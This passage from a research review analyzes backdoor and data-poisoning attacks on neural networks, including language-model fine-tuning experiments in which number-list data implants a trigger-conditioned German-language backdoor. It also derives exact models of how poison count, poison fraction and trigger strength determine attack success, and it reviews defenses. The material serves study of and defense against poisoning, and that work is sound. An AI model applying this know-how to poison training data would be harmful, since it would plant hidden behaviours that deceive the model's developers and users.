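Natural features can have the same effect. Yang and colleagues used photographs labeled by both object and setting, such as autumn or dim light. They removed every training image with a chosen setting, then put back a few that all showed the same kind of object. In five of nine trials, ten such images were enough to make the network significantly more likely to predict that object in other pictures with the same setting.

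Unlike the one-epoch calculation, their theoretical analysis of linear regression describes the best possible fit to unlimited data, so the result depends on the fraction of examples with the pattern. A very small fraction is enough for the model to learn the trigger when clean inputs hardly vary in the direction of the pattern and weight decay is weak. If clean inputs do vary in that direction, they also influence the trigger's weight, with an effect similar to weight decay. As the analysis predicts, adding noise to the training images or increasing weight decay weakened the association in their experiments, though neither removed it.

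### How quickly networks fit poisoned examples

If a trigger is an easy feature, training should fit poisoned examples sooner than clean ones. Li, Koren and colleagues (2021) tested this in *Anti-Backdoor Learning* with nine attacks, each poisoning 10% of CIFAR-10. The loss always fell much faster on poisoned images than on clean ones, and for six attacks the loss on poisoned images was almost zero after two epochs. Two of the other three attacks hide in the network's internal representation instead of using a plain visible pattern. The loss on poisoned images generally fell fastest for the attacks with the highest success rates.

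The comparison somewhat overstates how easy it is to learn a *rare* trigger. Ten percent of CIFAR-10 is 5,000 images, as many as in each of its ten classes, and Li and colleagues found that the loss fell more slowly with less poison. Still, the poisoned images were no more common than any class of clean images, so frequency alone can't explain why the network fitted them first. Four of the six attacks they tested at lower doses also had success rates near 100% even with 0.5% poison, or 250 images.

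Their defense provides more direct evidence that poisoned examples share one learned feature. Early in training, it pushes any example's loss back up when it falls below 0.5, which makes the quickly learned poison easier to spot. It then sets aside the 1% of examples with the lowest loss and later trains the network to get them wrong. This brought attack success rates close to chance. It worked even when half the training set was poisoned, which meant nearly all the poisoned images remained in the ordinary training data. If the network had memorized each poisoned image separately, unlearning a small sample of them should not have removed the backdoor.

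### Backdoors as strong features

Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues (2023) argue in *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks* that a backdoor trigger is just another feature in the data, and that no method can tell it from a natural one without further assumptions. To show this, they pasted computer-generated hats onto ImageNet photographs of cats and left the labels unchanged. The labels were still correct, and the images were plausible because cats can wear hats. The trained network was then more likely to classify a picture as a cat if it contained a hat.

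An attacker may not need to change the data. Adding a tennis ball to a photograph can make an ordinary ImageNet classifier predict "tennis ball", and adding antlers makes a CIFAR-10 classifier more likely to predict "deer". These objects fit most definitions of a backdoor trigger, but the network learned them from clean data. Detecting backdoors therefore requires an assumption about clean data or about the attack, such as that triggers are small or that poisoned examples have unusual internal representations. An attacker who knows the assumption can try to design an attack that violates it.

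Their own proposal is to assume that the trigger is the strongest feature in the data. They define g(k) as a model's average output on examples with a given feature when exactly k *other* training examples contain it. The strength of the feature at k is

s(k) = g(k + 1) − g(k)

A feature's strength at k is how much the model benefits from one more example of it when the training set already contains k. A rare breed of dog is a strong feature because each new photograph helps the model a lot with that breed, while grass is a weak one. A successful backdoor's trigger must be strong at some k, because the output is low with no poisoned examples and high with all of them.

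Khaddaj and colleagues put a red square on 500 CIFAR-10 images, 1% of the training set, and gave them all the same label. They then trained 100,000 models, each on a random half of the data. The output on a poisoned image that a model had not trained on rose steadily with the number of other poisoned images in its half, whereas the output on clean images did not change. The effect therefore carried over from one poisoned image to another, as it should if the network has learned a feature. But nearly all the random halves contained between about 215 and 285 poisoned images, so the experiment shows the slope in that range and not how many the attack needs. They also did not vary the amount of clean data while keeping the number of poisoned images fixed.

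They also tested whether the trigger was the strongest feature in eight attack settings. They estimated how much each training example gained from the presence of the poisoned ones, then compared the scores of poisoned and clean examples. In seven settings, a randomly chosen poisoned example scored higher than a clean one at least 97% of the time. In the eighth, where 5% of the training data was poisoned, the figure was only 61%. Each model in that setting had trained on about 1,250 poisoned images, and adding more no longer changed the output. With about 750 per model, the figure rose to 99%. The one-weight model behaves similarly, since the push from each poisoned example shrinks as p approaches 1.

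### When another feature already explains the label

A network may fail to learn a perfectly predictive feature if it first learns another feature that predicts the label. Tachet des Combes and colleagues called this gradient starvation. In their account, frequent features prevent a network from learning rarer ones that are equally informative. Once the network classifies an example correctly with high confidence, the example's gradient is close to zero, so the network learns little about its other features.

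Pezeshki, Kaba and colleagues (2020), in *Gradient Starvation*, proved a version of this for networks in the lazy regime, where the internal representation hardly changes. If training couples two features of unequal strength, the network's final response to the weaker one shrinks as the stronger one gets stronger. They illustrated this with two groups of points in a plane. When a narrow gap along the horizontal axis let a straight line separate the groups, a network with 500 hidden units learned to use that axis and ignored the other. Longer training, weight decay and a switch to Adam did not change this.

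How much this hurts an attacker with a rare trigger depends on whether the rest of the poisoned example supports or contradicts the attacker's label. A stop sign labeled as a speed limit has no other feature that explains the label, so the trigger receives nearly the full gradient. With m = 4 in the one-weight model, the first such example has a gradient of 0.982. If the rest of the input supports the label just as strongly, the gradient is 0.018, about 55 times smaller.

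In the attacks that Khaddaj and colleagues compared, the trigger was more effective when the images' natural features were less useful for predicting the label. In a clean-label attack, the attacker adds the trigger only to images that already belong to the target class. After one such attack with 5% poison, classifiers still recognized 72% of test images that carried the trigger, compared with about 87% of ordinary images. Attacks that used false labels and the same amount of poison reduced accuracy on triggered images to 11–13%, about the same as guessing among ten classes. A second kind of clean-label attack first alters the images to make their natural features less useful. With 5% poison, it reduced accuracy to 42%, a larger drop than the unaltered version achieved with twice as much poison, which left accuracy at 52%.

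### Clean data that makes a backdoor appear

Competition between features may also explain the results of Clarke and colleagues, in which clean data strengthened a backdoor. In their most extreme case, the poison had no measurable effect on its own. They instructed Qwen3-8B, an open language model, to answer only in German, then had it continue lists of numbers for a user called Michael. They kept only the replies that contained nothing but numbers. Such lists can still pass a trait from the model that generated them to another copy of that model, an effect known as subliminal learning.

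A copy fine-tuned on 5,000 of these lists never answered ordinary questions in German. Clarke and colleagues then added 100,000 lists that the model had written for other users without the German instruction. The new copy answered in German on 72% of the prompts that mentioned Michael and on none of the others. The extra training steps can't explain this, because training on the 5,000 poisoned lists alone for the same number of steps still gave 0%. Even 100,000 poisoned lists without clean ones gave at most 4%.

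With the total fixed at 30,000 lists, the rate was 0% with no poison, 59% with 30% poison and 0% with 100% poison. A second set of runs gave only 37% at 30% poison, so the height of the peak is uncertain. The experiment with outdated bird names had a similar pattern. With 5,000 training examples, both models answered in a 19th-century manner most often at intermediate poison fractions, and hardly ever when at least 60% of the data was poisoned. The absolute rates there are probably too high, because a language model scored the answers leniently. The researchers checked 220 answers that it had counted as 19th-century and found a coherent persona in only 55.5% of them.

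The digit experiment shows most clearly what goes wrong without clean examples of the poisoned digits. The training data contained 500 digits from 0 to 4 with a white patch in one corner, all labeled 7, along with correctly labeled, unpatched 5s, 6s, 8s and 9s. The trained network classified only 9.8% of patched 5s, 6s, 8s and 9s as 7, but it classified 83.5% of *unpatched* digits from 0 to 4 as 7. It had mostly learned to associate 7 with the digits 0 to 4 rather than with the patch. Adding 9,000 correctly labeled, unpatched digits from 0 to 4 to the training data contradicted that association. The network then classified 60.5% of the patched 5s, 6s, 8s and 9s as 7, and almost none without the patch.

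The effect also occurs with more harmful behavior. In another experiment, the poisoned examples were answers that exploit flaws in how a task is graded, each paired with a system prompt requesting such exploits. A model trained only on these examples gave misaligned answers to unrelated questions 6.7% of the time under the same system prompt. When clean examples replaced 80% of the training set, the rate under that prompt was 15.7%, but under a normal prompt it stayed close to the original model's rate.

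### What the effect depends on

The trigger is essential. When Clarke and colleagues removed all names from the number-list data, the rate of German answers fell to 0% in all nine settings they tried, including some where it had been above 90%.

The clean data also have to resemble the poison. The table compares closely matched clean data with less closely related data. The first three rows show how often the attacker's behavior occurs when the trigger is present, and the last shows the share of patched 5s, 6s, 8s and 9s classified as 7.

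| Experiment | Closely matched clean data | Less related clean data |
|---|---|---|
| German number lists | 33.6% | 0% (general instructions) |
| Bird names | 60.1% | at most 0.5% (general instructions) |
| Exploiting graders | 15.7% | 9.7% (general instructions) |
| Digits | 60.5% | 6.2% (other digits) |

Adapter capacity made little difference. Low-rank adapters of every rank from 1 to 64 learned the German backdoor in Gemma-3-4b-it, a smaller open model, with average peak rates between 83% and 94%. Training all the weights also produced the backdoor, although it later disappeared in six of nine runs.

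The optimizer mattered far more. With plain gradient descent, the German backdoor never appeared at any of three learning rates, while AdamW, a form of Adam, produced it in 88–98% of answers. In the bird experiment, the model trained with plain gradient descent learned some of the 19th-century manner, but showed it about equally with and without Michael's name. Clarke and colleagues note that the runs with plain gradient descent may have trained too little. Yang and colleagues found that Adam was only slightly better at learning rare patterns, so the optimizer may matter this much only when the poison is as subtle as number lists.

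The attack also required a minimum number of poisoned lists. With 100,000 clean lists, the model never gave a German answer when trained on 400 poisoned ones, but the average peak rate was 21% with 500 and 78% with 1,500. The model didn't need to train on the same lists repeatedly. Runs that went once through 50,000 different poisoned lists and a million clean ones averaged 84%, while two sets of runs that went ten times through a tenth of the data averaged 72% and 77%. The rate depended roughly on the total number of times the model trained on any poisoned list, which again points to a shared feature.

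### Why contrast helps

Clarke and colleagues explain the effect with a regression model that has one feature for the task, such as continuing a list of numbers, and one for the trigger, a single name. The two always occur together in the poisoned data. A penalty on large weights then favors the first, because the network represents the task much more strongly than the name and can fit the trait with a smaller weight on the task feature. A trait linked to number lists doesn't appear when the model answers an ordinary question about the weather, because the question doesn't contain the task.

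Let T and G be the parts of the trait that the model links to the task and to the trigger, and θ the full strength of the trait. Apart from random noise, training minimizes

n_p(θ − T − G)² + (a + q·n_c)T² + c·G²

Here n_p and n_c are the numbers of poisoned and clean examples, and q runs from 0 to 1 and measures how closely the clean tasks match the poisoned ones. The penalty on T is worth a examples and the penalty on G is worth c, with c much larger than a. Clean examples contain the task without the trait, so each one adds to the cost of linking the trait to the task. At the minimum, n_p(θ − T − G), (a + q·n_c)T and c·G are all equal. Solving for the trigger's share, L = G/θ, gives their formula:

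L = 1/(1 + c/n_p + c/(a + q·n_c))

With a = 50, c = 1,500, 5,000 poisoned examples and no clean ones, L = 1/(1 + 0.3 + 30), or about 0.03. Adding 100,000 clean examples of exactly the same kind (q = 1) shrinks the last term from 30 to 0.015 and raises L to 0.76. The closeness to the measured 0% and 72% means little, because a and c are illustrative values and L is not a rate of German answers. The shape of the curve is more informative. Adding poison without clean examples for contrast can never raise L above a/(a + c), about 0.03 here, and adding clean data can never raise it above 1/(1 + c/n_p).

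This upper limit also suggests how the result fits with the count rule. Once there is enough matched clean data, the last term is negligible, and L depends only on the number of poisoned examples. Pretraining datasets may already contain enough. In Souly and colleagues' experiments, the poisoned documents began with ordinary text, and the rest of the dataset contained a huge amount of ordinary text that did not turn into gibberish. If so, adding more would not change the backdoor's strength.

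The conclusion assumes that c stays fixed as the dataset grows, which is true if the developer adds a fixed penalty to the *sum* of the losses. If the penalty is fixed relative to the *average* loss, c grows in proportion to the dataset, and the limit depends on the poison fraction rather than the poison count. Weight decay causes the same switch in the one-weight model.

Some measurements contradict the formula. Gemma-3-4b-it learned the German backdoor without any clean data when there was enough poison, with an average peak rate of 26% for 50,000 poisoned lists and 100% for 200,000. In Qwen3-8B, with only 500 poisoned lists, adding clean lists eventually weakened the effect. Two runs with 25,000 clean lists peaked at 10% and 24%, while two with 200,000 peaked at 0% and 2%.

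Neither this formula nor the one-weight model predicts the effect of batch size. With 500 poisoned and 100,000 clean lists, batches of 16, 32 or 64 never produced the backdoor, although smaller batches mean more steps. Batches of 256 produced some German answers in all three runs. The backdoor seems to need about one poisoned example per batch on average, at least when poisoned examples are this few. However, Souly and colleagues created backdoors in pretraining with poison spread far more thinly. Clarke and colleagues therefore present their formula as a simplified hypothesis.

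Apart from the digit classifier, their evidence comes from fine-tuning two small language models, almost always with low-rank adapters and usually with the name Michael as the trigger. They did not test pretraining or full fine-tuning of larger models, so it is unknown whether ordinary web text provides the kind of contrast that their number lists needed.

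## What exactly solvable models say about poison fraction and trigger strength

Networks need fewer examples to learn a strong trigger than a weak one, as Yang and colleagues found with patterns added to images. Researchers would find it hard to determine how many fewer for a real network, but they can calculate this exactly for some simple models. The formulas also show whether an attacker needs a fixed number of poisoned examples or a fixed fraction of the data.

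### Two clouds of data and a shifted group

In these models, the clean data form two classes, each a Gaussian cloud with examples scattered around a center in a bell-curve pattern. The clouds have the same shape, and they overlap, so even the best classifier makes some errors.

The attacker takes some examples from one class, shifts them all by the same amount in the same direction, and relabels them as the other class. This shift is the trigger. Its direction represents the kind of pattern, and its length represents how strong or visible the pattern is. The direction is unrelated to the difference between the classes, so a model trained on clean data doesn't use it.

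Seddik and Seddik (2026), in *Why Backdooring Neural Networks Is So Easy?*, solved this problem for two models trained by least squares on unlimited data. One is linear, so its score is a weighted sum of the input's numbers. It stands for lazy training. The other model adds a quadratic feature:

score = w·x + (β/2)(u·x)² + c

The vector u is the direction the feature responds to. To represent feature learning, Seddik and Seddik assume that u has already turned toward the trigger.

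Let f be the poisoned share of the whole dataset. Let s be the strength of the trigger divided by the natural spread (standard deviation) of the clean data in the same direction. Poisoning moves the scores of triggered inputs toward the attacker's label, up to some maximum. When poison is rare and the trigger is strong, the share of that maximum is

linear model: f·s² / (1 + f·s²)

quadratic feature: f·s⁴ / (2 + f·s⁴)

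(Seddik and Seddik count poison as a share of one class, which is twice its share of the whole dataset.)

For a classifier with 93.3% clean accuracy, attack success rises from 6.7%, the classifier's ordinary error rate, to at most 98.5%. It reaches 90% at about 76% of the maximum shift. The table lists the trigger strength needed for 90% success, in units of the natural spread.

| Poison fraction | Linear model | Quadratic feature |
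|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 25 | 6 |
| 0.005% | 251 | 19 |
| 0.00005% | 2,507 | 60 |

In the linear model, the required trigger strength is proportional to f^(−1/2), where f is the poison fraction, so a hundredfold cut in f requires a trigger 10 times as strong. With the quadratic feature, the required strength is proportional to f^(−1/4), so the same cut requires a trigger only 3.2 times as strong.

### Where the fourth power comes from

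In the linear model, training produces a weight on the trigger's direction that is proportional to f·s, where f is the poison fraction and s is the trigger's strength. At test time, the model multiplies this weight by s again, so the trigger's effect on the output is proportional to f·s².

The quadratic feature squares the trigger's strength in both training and testing. A trigger of strength 4 gives the feature a value of about 16, so training changes β in proportion to 16f, and a triggered test input multiplies β by 16. The effect is therefore proportional to 256f, compared with 16f in the linear model. For a trigger of strength 1, squaring makes no difference, and the quadratic feature adds only about half of the linear effect.

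The exponent of 4 comes from choosing a quadratic feature. By the same reasoning, a cubic feature would give f·s⁶. A quadratic feature also responds equally to positive and negative values, so subtracting a strong trigger pattern from an input would activate the backdoor about as well as adding it. Real networks can learn features without this symmetry, so we have no reason to expect their exponent to be exactly 4.

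### Lazy training against feature learning

The quadratic feature helps the attacker only if its direction overlaps enough with the trigger's. If 1% of the source class is poisoned, the feature contributes more than the linear weights only when the overlap is at least about 32% of its maximum. If 0.01% is poisoned, an overlap of 10% is enough. In 3,072 dimensions, as in a small color photograph, a random direction typically has an overlap of only about 2%. A feature that stays at its random starting direction therefore barely helps detect the trigger, and the model behaves like the linear one.

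Seddik and Seddik also tested a direction learned in training. It had 95% of the maximum overlap for a trigger of strength 4 and 64% for one of strength 16, which supports their assumption that training turns the feature toward the trigger. But poison made up 5% of the data in this test, and the calculation assumed unlimited examples. The result doesn't show whether a network can find the direction from a few hundred poisoned examples among many millions, which is the harder part of explaining why so few are enough.

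They then compared the models on synthetic data and on data drawn from Gaussian clouds fitted to three image datasets. The table shows results with 1% of the source class (0.5% of all data) poisoned. Here the trigger's length is measured in the units of the data, not in units of its natural spread. Each cell lists the result with feature learning first, then the linear one.

| Data | Clean accuracy | Attack success, length 1 | Attack success, length 5 |
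|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (handwritten 3s and 8s) | 97% / 85% | 97% / 15% | 100% / 59% |
| Fashion-MNIST (pullovers and coats) | 97% / 94% | 95% / 7% | 99% / 25% |
| CIFAR-10 (ships and birds) | 71% / 66% | 53% / 33% | 99% / 42% |
| Synthetic | 93% / 93% | 8% / 8% | 70% / 33% |

The two models differ sharply on MNIST, but the comparison is not a clean test of the theory. The linear model has 85% clean accuracy, so it misclassifies 15% of inputs even without the trigger, and its 15% attack success means the backdoor had essentially no effect. The theory also predicts that the two models have the same clean accuracy, but here they differ by 12 points.

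The fourth-power law doesn't easily explain the 97% success rate either. At this poison fraction and clean accuracy, the law requires a trigger about seven times as large as the natural spread, so a trigger of length 1 would be large enough only if the spread were about 0.14. But Seddik and Seddik placed the trigger in the direction where the images vary most, and in MNIST the spread in that direction is far larger than 0.14 when pixel values run from 0 to 1. Something besides the trigger feature probably contributed to the gap.

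The synthetic data give a fairer comparison because both models have the same clean accuracy on them. A trigger of length 1 had no effect on either model, and one of length 5 was about twice as effective with feature learning. Seddik and Seddik also trained an ordinary neural network with and without feature learning. With it, a weaker trigger was enough for the attack to work at every poison fraction they tried.

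In the simple models, the fitted exponents relating trigger strength to poison fraction were close to −1/4 and −1/2 on all four datasets, for poison fractions from 0.5% to 18% of all data. In the compute-optimal pretraining runs by Souly and colleagues, 250 poisoned documents made up a share of the data less than a hundredth of the lowest fraction fitted, so applying the law to those runs is a very long extrapolation.

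### Does the law explain a near-constant count?

At a fixed trigger strength s, Seddik and Seddik's law predicts a fixed poison *fraction* f, because f·s⁴ stays the same only if f does. With 22 times more data, an attacker would therefore need 22 times more poisoned examples. This conflicts with the near-constant poison count in language models, for which Seddik and Seddik offer the law as a mechanism.

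If an attacker keeps the number of poisoned documents at 250 while the dataset grows 22-fold, as it did between the smallest and largest compute-optimal runs, the poison fraction falls by a factor of 22. To compensate, the trigger must become 22^(1/4), or about 2.2, times as strong with feature learning and 22^(1/2), or about 4.7, times as strong without it. Souly and colleagues used the same trigger phrase in all their runs.

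Larger models might represent the same phrase more strongly relative to ordinary text. A 2.2-fold increase between 600 million and 13 billion parameters doesn't seem impossible, although Seddik and Seddik provide no evidence for it. But this can't explain the GPT-3.5 fine-tuning results, because the starting model and trigger stayed the same. For a dataset a hundred times larger, the law would require a trigger 3.2 times as strong, yet the number of poisoned examples needed hardly changed.

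The law helps explain why very small poison fractions can work. Feature learning greatly reduces the trigger strength needed at those fractions, but the number of poisoned examples still grows in proportion to the size of the dataset.

### What finite training might change

The fixed fraction arises because clean data vary in the trigger's direction. Any weight on that direction adds errors to the clean examples' scores, so training on them pulls the weight toward zero, as weight decay does. With unlimited data and complete training, the final weight therefore depends on the poison fraction.

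Seddik and Seddik leave finite training for future work, but the gradient of their loss suggests what would happen. Apart from constants, and while the weight is still small, the linear model's trigger weight w changes at each step by

learning rate × (f × trigger length − spread² × w)

At the start of training, w is close to zero and so is the pull from clean data. During this period, w therefore grows with the number of poisoned examples the model has trained on, however much clean data lies between them. The pull matters only after about 1/(learning rate × spread²) steps. With a learning rate of 0.01, that is 100 steps for a spread of 1 and a million steps for a spread of 0.01.

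As in the one-weight model, the attack's success therefore depends on the number of poisoned examples in a short run and on their fraction of the data in a long one. In a short run, it depends on that number times the square of the trigger's length. The less clean data vary along the trigger's direction, the longer a run can be and still count as short, so success with a rare and distinctive trigger could depend on the number of poisoned examples even in a very long run. The calculation leaves out random variation between batches and the time it takes to learn a feature.

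### A test trigger of fixed strength

So far the trigger has had the same strength in training and at test time. But an attacker may be able to change training examples more freely than test inputs, since a sticker on a real stop sign can only be so large. *When Stronger Triggers Backfire* (Flynn, Goldhirsh and colleagues, 2026) therefore varies the trigger's strength in training while keeping it fixed at test time. The paper analyzes regularized linear classifiers on the same kind of Gaussian data, with the number of input dimensions comparable to the number of training examples.

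Attack success rose with the strength of the training trigger, reached a peak and then fell. With a squared loss, a small poison fraction and weak regularization, the weight on the trigger is roughly proportional to

f·s / (1 + f·s²)

where s is the strength of the training trigger. This weight is largest at s = 1/√f, which is 10 for 1% poison. The table leaves out constant factors.

| Training trigger | Weight on the trigger | Effect of a test trigger of strength 2 | Effect if the test trigger matches the training trigger |
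|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.019 | 0.04 | 0.04 |
| 10 | 0.050 | 0.10 | 0.50 |
| 50 | 0.019 | 0.04 | 0.96 |

When the training trigger is very strong, a small weight is enough to produce the attacker's label, and the squared loss penalizes a larger one. With such a small weight, a weaker trigger at test time has little effect. The weight also stays small with a logistic loss, because confidently classified examples produce almost no gradient.

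The last column shows why Seddik and Seddik found no such peak. The two papers agree on the model but let the attacker change different things. In Seddik and Seddik, the test trigger grows with the training trigger, so the smaller weight is multiplied by a larger strength. This gives their linear law, f·s²/(1 + f·s²).

Adjusting the strength of the training trigger doesn't give the attacker a count rule either. The largest weight this can produce is proportional to √f, where f is the poison fraction, so cutting f by a factor of 22 cuts that weight by a factor of 4.7. A test trigger of fixed strength would then be much less effective. When the training trigger is very strong, adding poison can reduce the weight on it, because the extra mislabeled examples weaken the clean evidence and less weight is needed to override it.

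Flynn and colleagues found the same peak when they trained ResNet18 to distinguish airplanes from cars. They poisoned 5% of the data with a two-by-two-pixel patch in one corner and averaged 25 runs for each trigger strength. Logistic regression on the same photographs also behaved much as the theory predicted.

### Directions where clean data hardly vary

A trigger of a given length works best against a linear model in the direction where clean data vary least, because clean examples counteract it least there. Flynn and colleagues prove this for the squared loss and found the same tendency in ResNet18. Seddik and Seddik's formula also implies it, because the formula divides the trigger's length by the natural spread, although they write that triggers are easier in directions of high variance.

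This also affects how to compare the two papers' results, because strength measured in pixels and strength measured against the spread can rank the same triggers differently. A barely visible pattern can be a stronger trigger than a prominent one if clean images almost never vary in the way the faint pattern does but often vary in the way the prominent one does.

### Why stronger triggers can do less general damage

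Flynn and colleagues also found that clean accuracy rises with the strength of the training trigger. Without a trigger, the poisoned images are just airplanes labeled as cars, and the model can fit them only by weakening its rule for telling airplanes from cars. A strong trigger lets the model fit them separately, which leaves more of that rule intact.

Weakening the rule doesn't necessarily reduce accuracy. If every weight in a linear classifier shrinks by half, every score keeps its sign, so every prediction stays the same. With finite data, though, the weights also contain random errors, which more easily overwhelm a weaker clean signal. Flynn and colleagues estimate that this noise accounted for about 20% of the variance of the classifier's scores on the photographs. The noise disappears with unlimited data, so accuracy then doesn't depend on how far the signal has shrunk.

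In this model, increasing the trigger strength turns an untargeted attack into a conditional one. With no trigger, the attack only mislabels one class, which worsens performance on ordinary inputs. That performance recovers as the trigger gets stronger. If the test trigger is fixed, the attacker gains most on triggered inputs when the training trigger has intermediate strength.

### When one poisoned example is enough

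If clean data don't vary at all in the trigger's direction, they can't counteract the backdoor. Peinemann, Arnold and colleagues (2025) prove in *Provable one-poison backdoor attacks on linear models and ReLU neural networks* that a single poisoned example can then be enough to implant it, however large the dataset is.

Their linear classifier uses the hinge loss, which for the attacker's label is max(0, 1 − score). The loss is positive until the score reaches 1 and zero from there on. Training also penalizes large weights. Suppose the poisoned example lies entirely in an unused direction and has length r. The part of the training objective that involves its weight w is

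w²/2 + C × max(0, 1 − w·r)

where C sets the importance of fitting the data relative to keeping weights small. While the score w·r is below 1, the objective is lowest at w = C·r, which would give a score of C·r². If r is greater than 1/√C, that value is above 1, so the weight stops growing when the score reaches exactly 1. With C = 1, any example longer than 1 is enough. The number of clean examples doesn't appear, because none of them affects w.

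At test time, the attacker multiplies the poisoned example by B, the largest absolute score the model can give, and adds the result to an input. This raises the score by at least B, enough to overcome any evidence for the correct label. The trigger may therefore have to be several times as large at test time as in training.

As with the formula by Clarke and colleagues, the result also depends on whether the penalty on weights is fixed relative to the sum of the losses or to their average. With the average, C becomes C₀/n, where C₀ is a constant and n is the size of the dataset. The required length is then √(n/C₀). With C₀ = 1 and 10,000 examples, it rises from 1 to 100. For k identical poisoned examples, the same calculation gives

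summed loss: k × r² > 1/C

averaged loss: (k/n) × r² > 1/C₀

With the summed loss, the result depends on the number of poisoned examples, while the averaged loss gives the same fraction^(−1/2) law as Seddik and Seddik's linear model. Therefore, if the penalty on weights grows with the dataset, a fixed number of poisoned examples may not suffice even when the trigger lies in an unused direction.

### When the direction is not empty

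An attacker may not know of an unused direction. Peinemann and colleagues therefore also consider a random one, which is nearly perpendicular to every clean example when the input has many dimensions. Let R be the length of the longest clean example and τ the largest cosine between the random direction and any clean example. One poisoned example is enough if its length r satisfies

r > ½(nτR + √(n²τ²R² + 4/C))

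The proof allows for the worst case, in which every clean example opposes the poison as strongly as possible. With 10,000 examples and τ = 0.1, the poisoned example must be about 1,000 times as long as the longest clean one. The required length grows in proportion to the dataset, so the theorem doesn't show that one ordinary-looking example is enough however large the dataset is.

The lengths in their experiments were much smaller. A single poisoned example was enough to make the attack succeed every time on all five classification datasets. One of these was CIFAR-10, where a network with five hidden layers was trained on 50,000 images. The poisoned image was no longer than the longest clean one, but the test patch was about four times as long. A patch that large mostly replaces the original image, unlike the small marks used in most backdoor attacks.

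The proof for neural networks relies on this effect. It covers ReLU networks, which replace negative values with zero between layers, and assumes they have no constant terms, so doubling the input doubles the output. As the attacker enlarges the patch, the input comes to resemble a scaled copy of the poisoned example, which the network has learned to label as the attacker wants. The theorem also requires very wide layers whose weights stay close to their random starting values, so it applies mainly to lazy training.

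### Sparse regions near the decision boundary

Clean data can also be scarce between two classes, even if they vary in every direction. *The Eminence in Shadow* (Feng, Pu and colleagues, 2026) argues that a few mislabeled examples near the decision boundary can move it a long way, because few clean examples hold it in place. The paper derives a bound on the attack's probability of failure that falls exponentially with the number of poisoned examples.

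The bound assumes that each poisoned example shifts the boundary independently of the others, which is doubtful when they all share a trigger. It also assumes that the loss is strongly convex, meaning that it curves upward in every direction, which is generally not true of deep networks. Even under these assumptions, the exponential decline starts only once the combined shift is large enough to carry inputs across the boundary. Feng and colleagues bound each example's shift by an amount proportional to 1/N, where N is the dataset size. If the boundary region stays the same width, the number of poisoned examples needed to cross it grows with N, so this argument doesn't give a fixed count either.

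### Fixed fraction or fixed count

The table compares what an attacker would need to succeed with the same poison count after the dataset grows 22-fold.

| Model and training | Success depends on | Required increase in trigger strength |
|---|---|---|
| Linear, clean data vary along the trigger | fraction × strength² | 4.7 times |
| Quadratic feature aligned with the trigger | fraction × strength⁴ | 2.2 times |
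| Linear, best training trigger for a given test trigger | fraction × test strength² | 4.7 times |
| Linear, unused direction, averaged loss with a fixed penalty | fraction × strength² | 4.7 times |
| Linear, unused direction, summed loss with a fixed penalty | count × strength² | none |
| Linear, run too short for clean data to pull the weight back | count × strength² | none |

Feature learning changes the exponent on trigger strength, which makes weak triggers and small poison fractions more effective. This is separate from whether the attack's success depends on the number of poisoned examples or their fraction. It depends on the number only if neither clean examples nor the penalty on weights removes much of what the model learned from the poison.

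A rare phrase in a language model seems close to this case, because ordinary training text doesn't contain it and so at the input it resembles an unused direction. But inside the model, the phrase shares word fragments and features with other text, and those features vary. Developers also usually average the loss and apply weight decay, which would eventually make the attack depend on the poison fraction, although pretraining may end before that happens. To test which case applies, researchers could measure how much ordinary text varies along the internal direction that represents each trigger, then check whether triggers with more variation need more poisoned documents as the dataset grows.

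## Little interference with the clean task

In the solvable models, much depended on whether clean examples reduce the weight on the trigger. According to the low-interference explanation, clean examples mostly don't do this in real networks, because the backdoor and the clean task depend on different directions in parameter space, so training on one has little effect on the other.

This explanation often merges two claims. The first is that the attack leaves clean accuracy intact, which keeps it hidden. This can't explain why the attack needs few poisoned examples, because a model that learned nothing from the poison would also keep its clean accuracy. The second claim, that clean data do not erase the attack, explains why a few are enough.

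### Interference as an inner product

Let g_c be the gradient of the clean loss and g_p the gradient of the loss on a poisoned example. A training step on the poisoned example moves the parameters by −η·g_p, where η is the learning rate. To a first approximation, the step changes the clean loss by

−η × (g_c · g_p)

The inner product g_c · g_p multiplies the two gradients parameter by parameter and adds up the results. If it is negative, the gradients point in opposing directions on balance, and the step raises the clean loss. If it is zero, the step leaves the clean loss nearly unchanged.

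A step on clean data changes the poison loss by as much as a step on poisoned data changes the clean loss. Over a whole run, though, the interference is not symmetric, because there are far more clean steps than poisoned ones. Suppose each step raises the other loss by one millionth. Then 250 poisoned steps raise the clean loss by 0.00025, too little to notice. Ten million clean steps would raise the poison loss by 10 if the effect stayed constant, more than enough to erase a backdoor.

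Keeping the number of poisoned examples small therefore preserves clean accuracy almost automatically. The backdoor survives only under a much stricter condition, that its inner product with clean gradients is extremely small or varies in sign so that the effects cancel.

### The same false label with and without a trigger

A made-up classifier with two weights shows what a trigger changes. The one-weight model treated the evidence against the attacker's label as fixed. Here it is a trainable weight v that all inputs share:

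score for the attacker's label = w·t − v

As before, t is the strength of the trigger and is zero on clean inputs. Training on clean data has brought v to 4, while w is still zero, so the model gives the attacker's label a probability of 1.8%.

The gradient with respect to the weights (v, w) is (−0.018, 0) for a clean example, (0.982, 0) for a poisoned example without a trigger, and (0.982, −0.982) for a poisoned example with a trigger of strength 1. Both poisoned gradients have an inner product of about −0.018 with the clean gradient, so at this point they interfere with the clean task equally.

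The difference appears as training continues because the example without a trigger can lower its loss only by reducing v, which every clean example depends on, while the triggered example can also raise w, which no clean example uses. The table shows the result of training on one poisoned example until the attacker's label reaches a probability of 50%. The last column shows the result after clean training has brought v back to 4.

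| Poisoned example | v when the attacker's label reaches 50% | Probability of the correct label on a clean input | Probability of the attacker's label after v returns to 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No trigger | 0 | 50% | 1.8% |
| Trigger of strength 1 | 2 | 88% | 12% |
| Trigger of strength 3 | 3.6 | 97% | 40% |

Clean training completely undoes the untriggered attack but only partly undoes the triggered ones, because it restores v and doesn't change w. More poisoned examples can then raise w further until the model fits both the clean and the poisoned examples. Without a trigger, the model can't fit both the clean and the poisoned label for the same input, so the attacker needs to control some fraction of the data.

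In a real network, clean examples also have some effect on the parameters that detect the trigger. The toy model can't predict how large this effect is, so it has to be measured experimentally.

### Why clean loss rises with the square of the poison fraction

The inner product describes a single step. Halder and colleagues prove a related result about where training ends up. Suppose a model has reached the minimum of the clean loss, and an attacker then replaces a fraction ε of the data with poison. The training loss becomes

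(1 − ε) × clean loss + ε × poison loss

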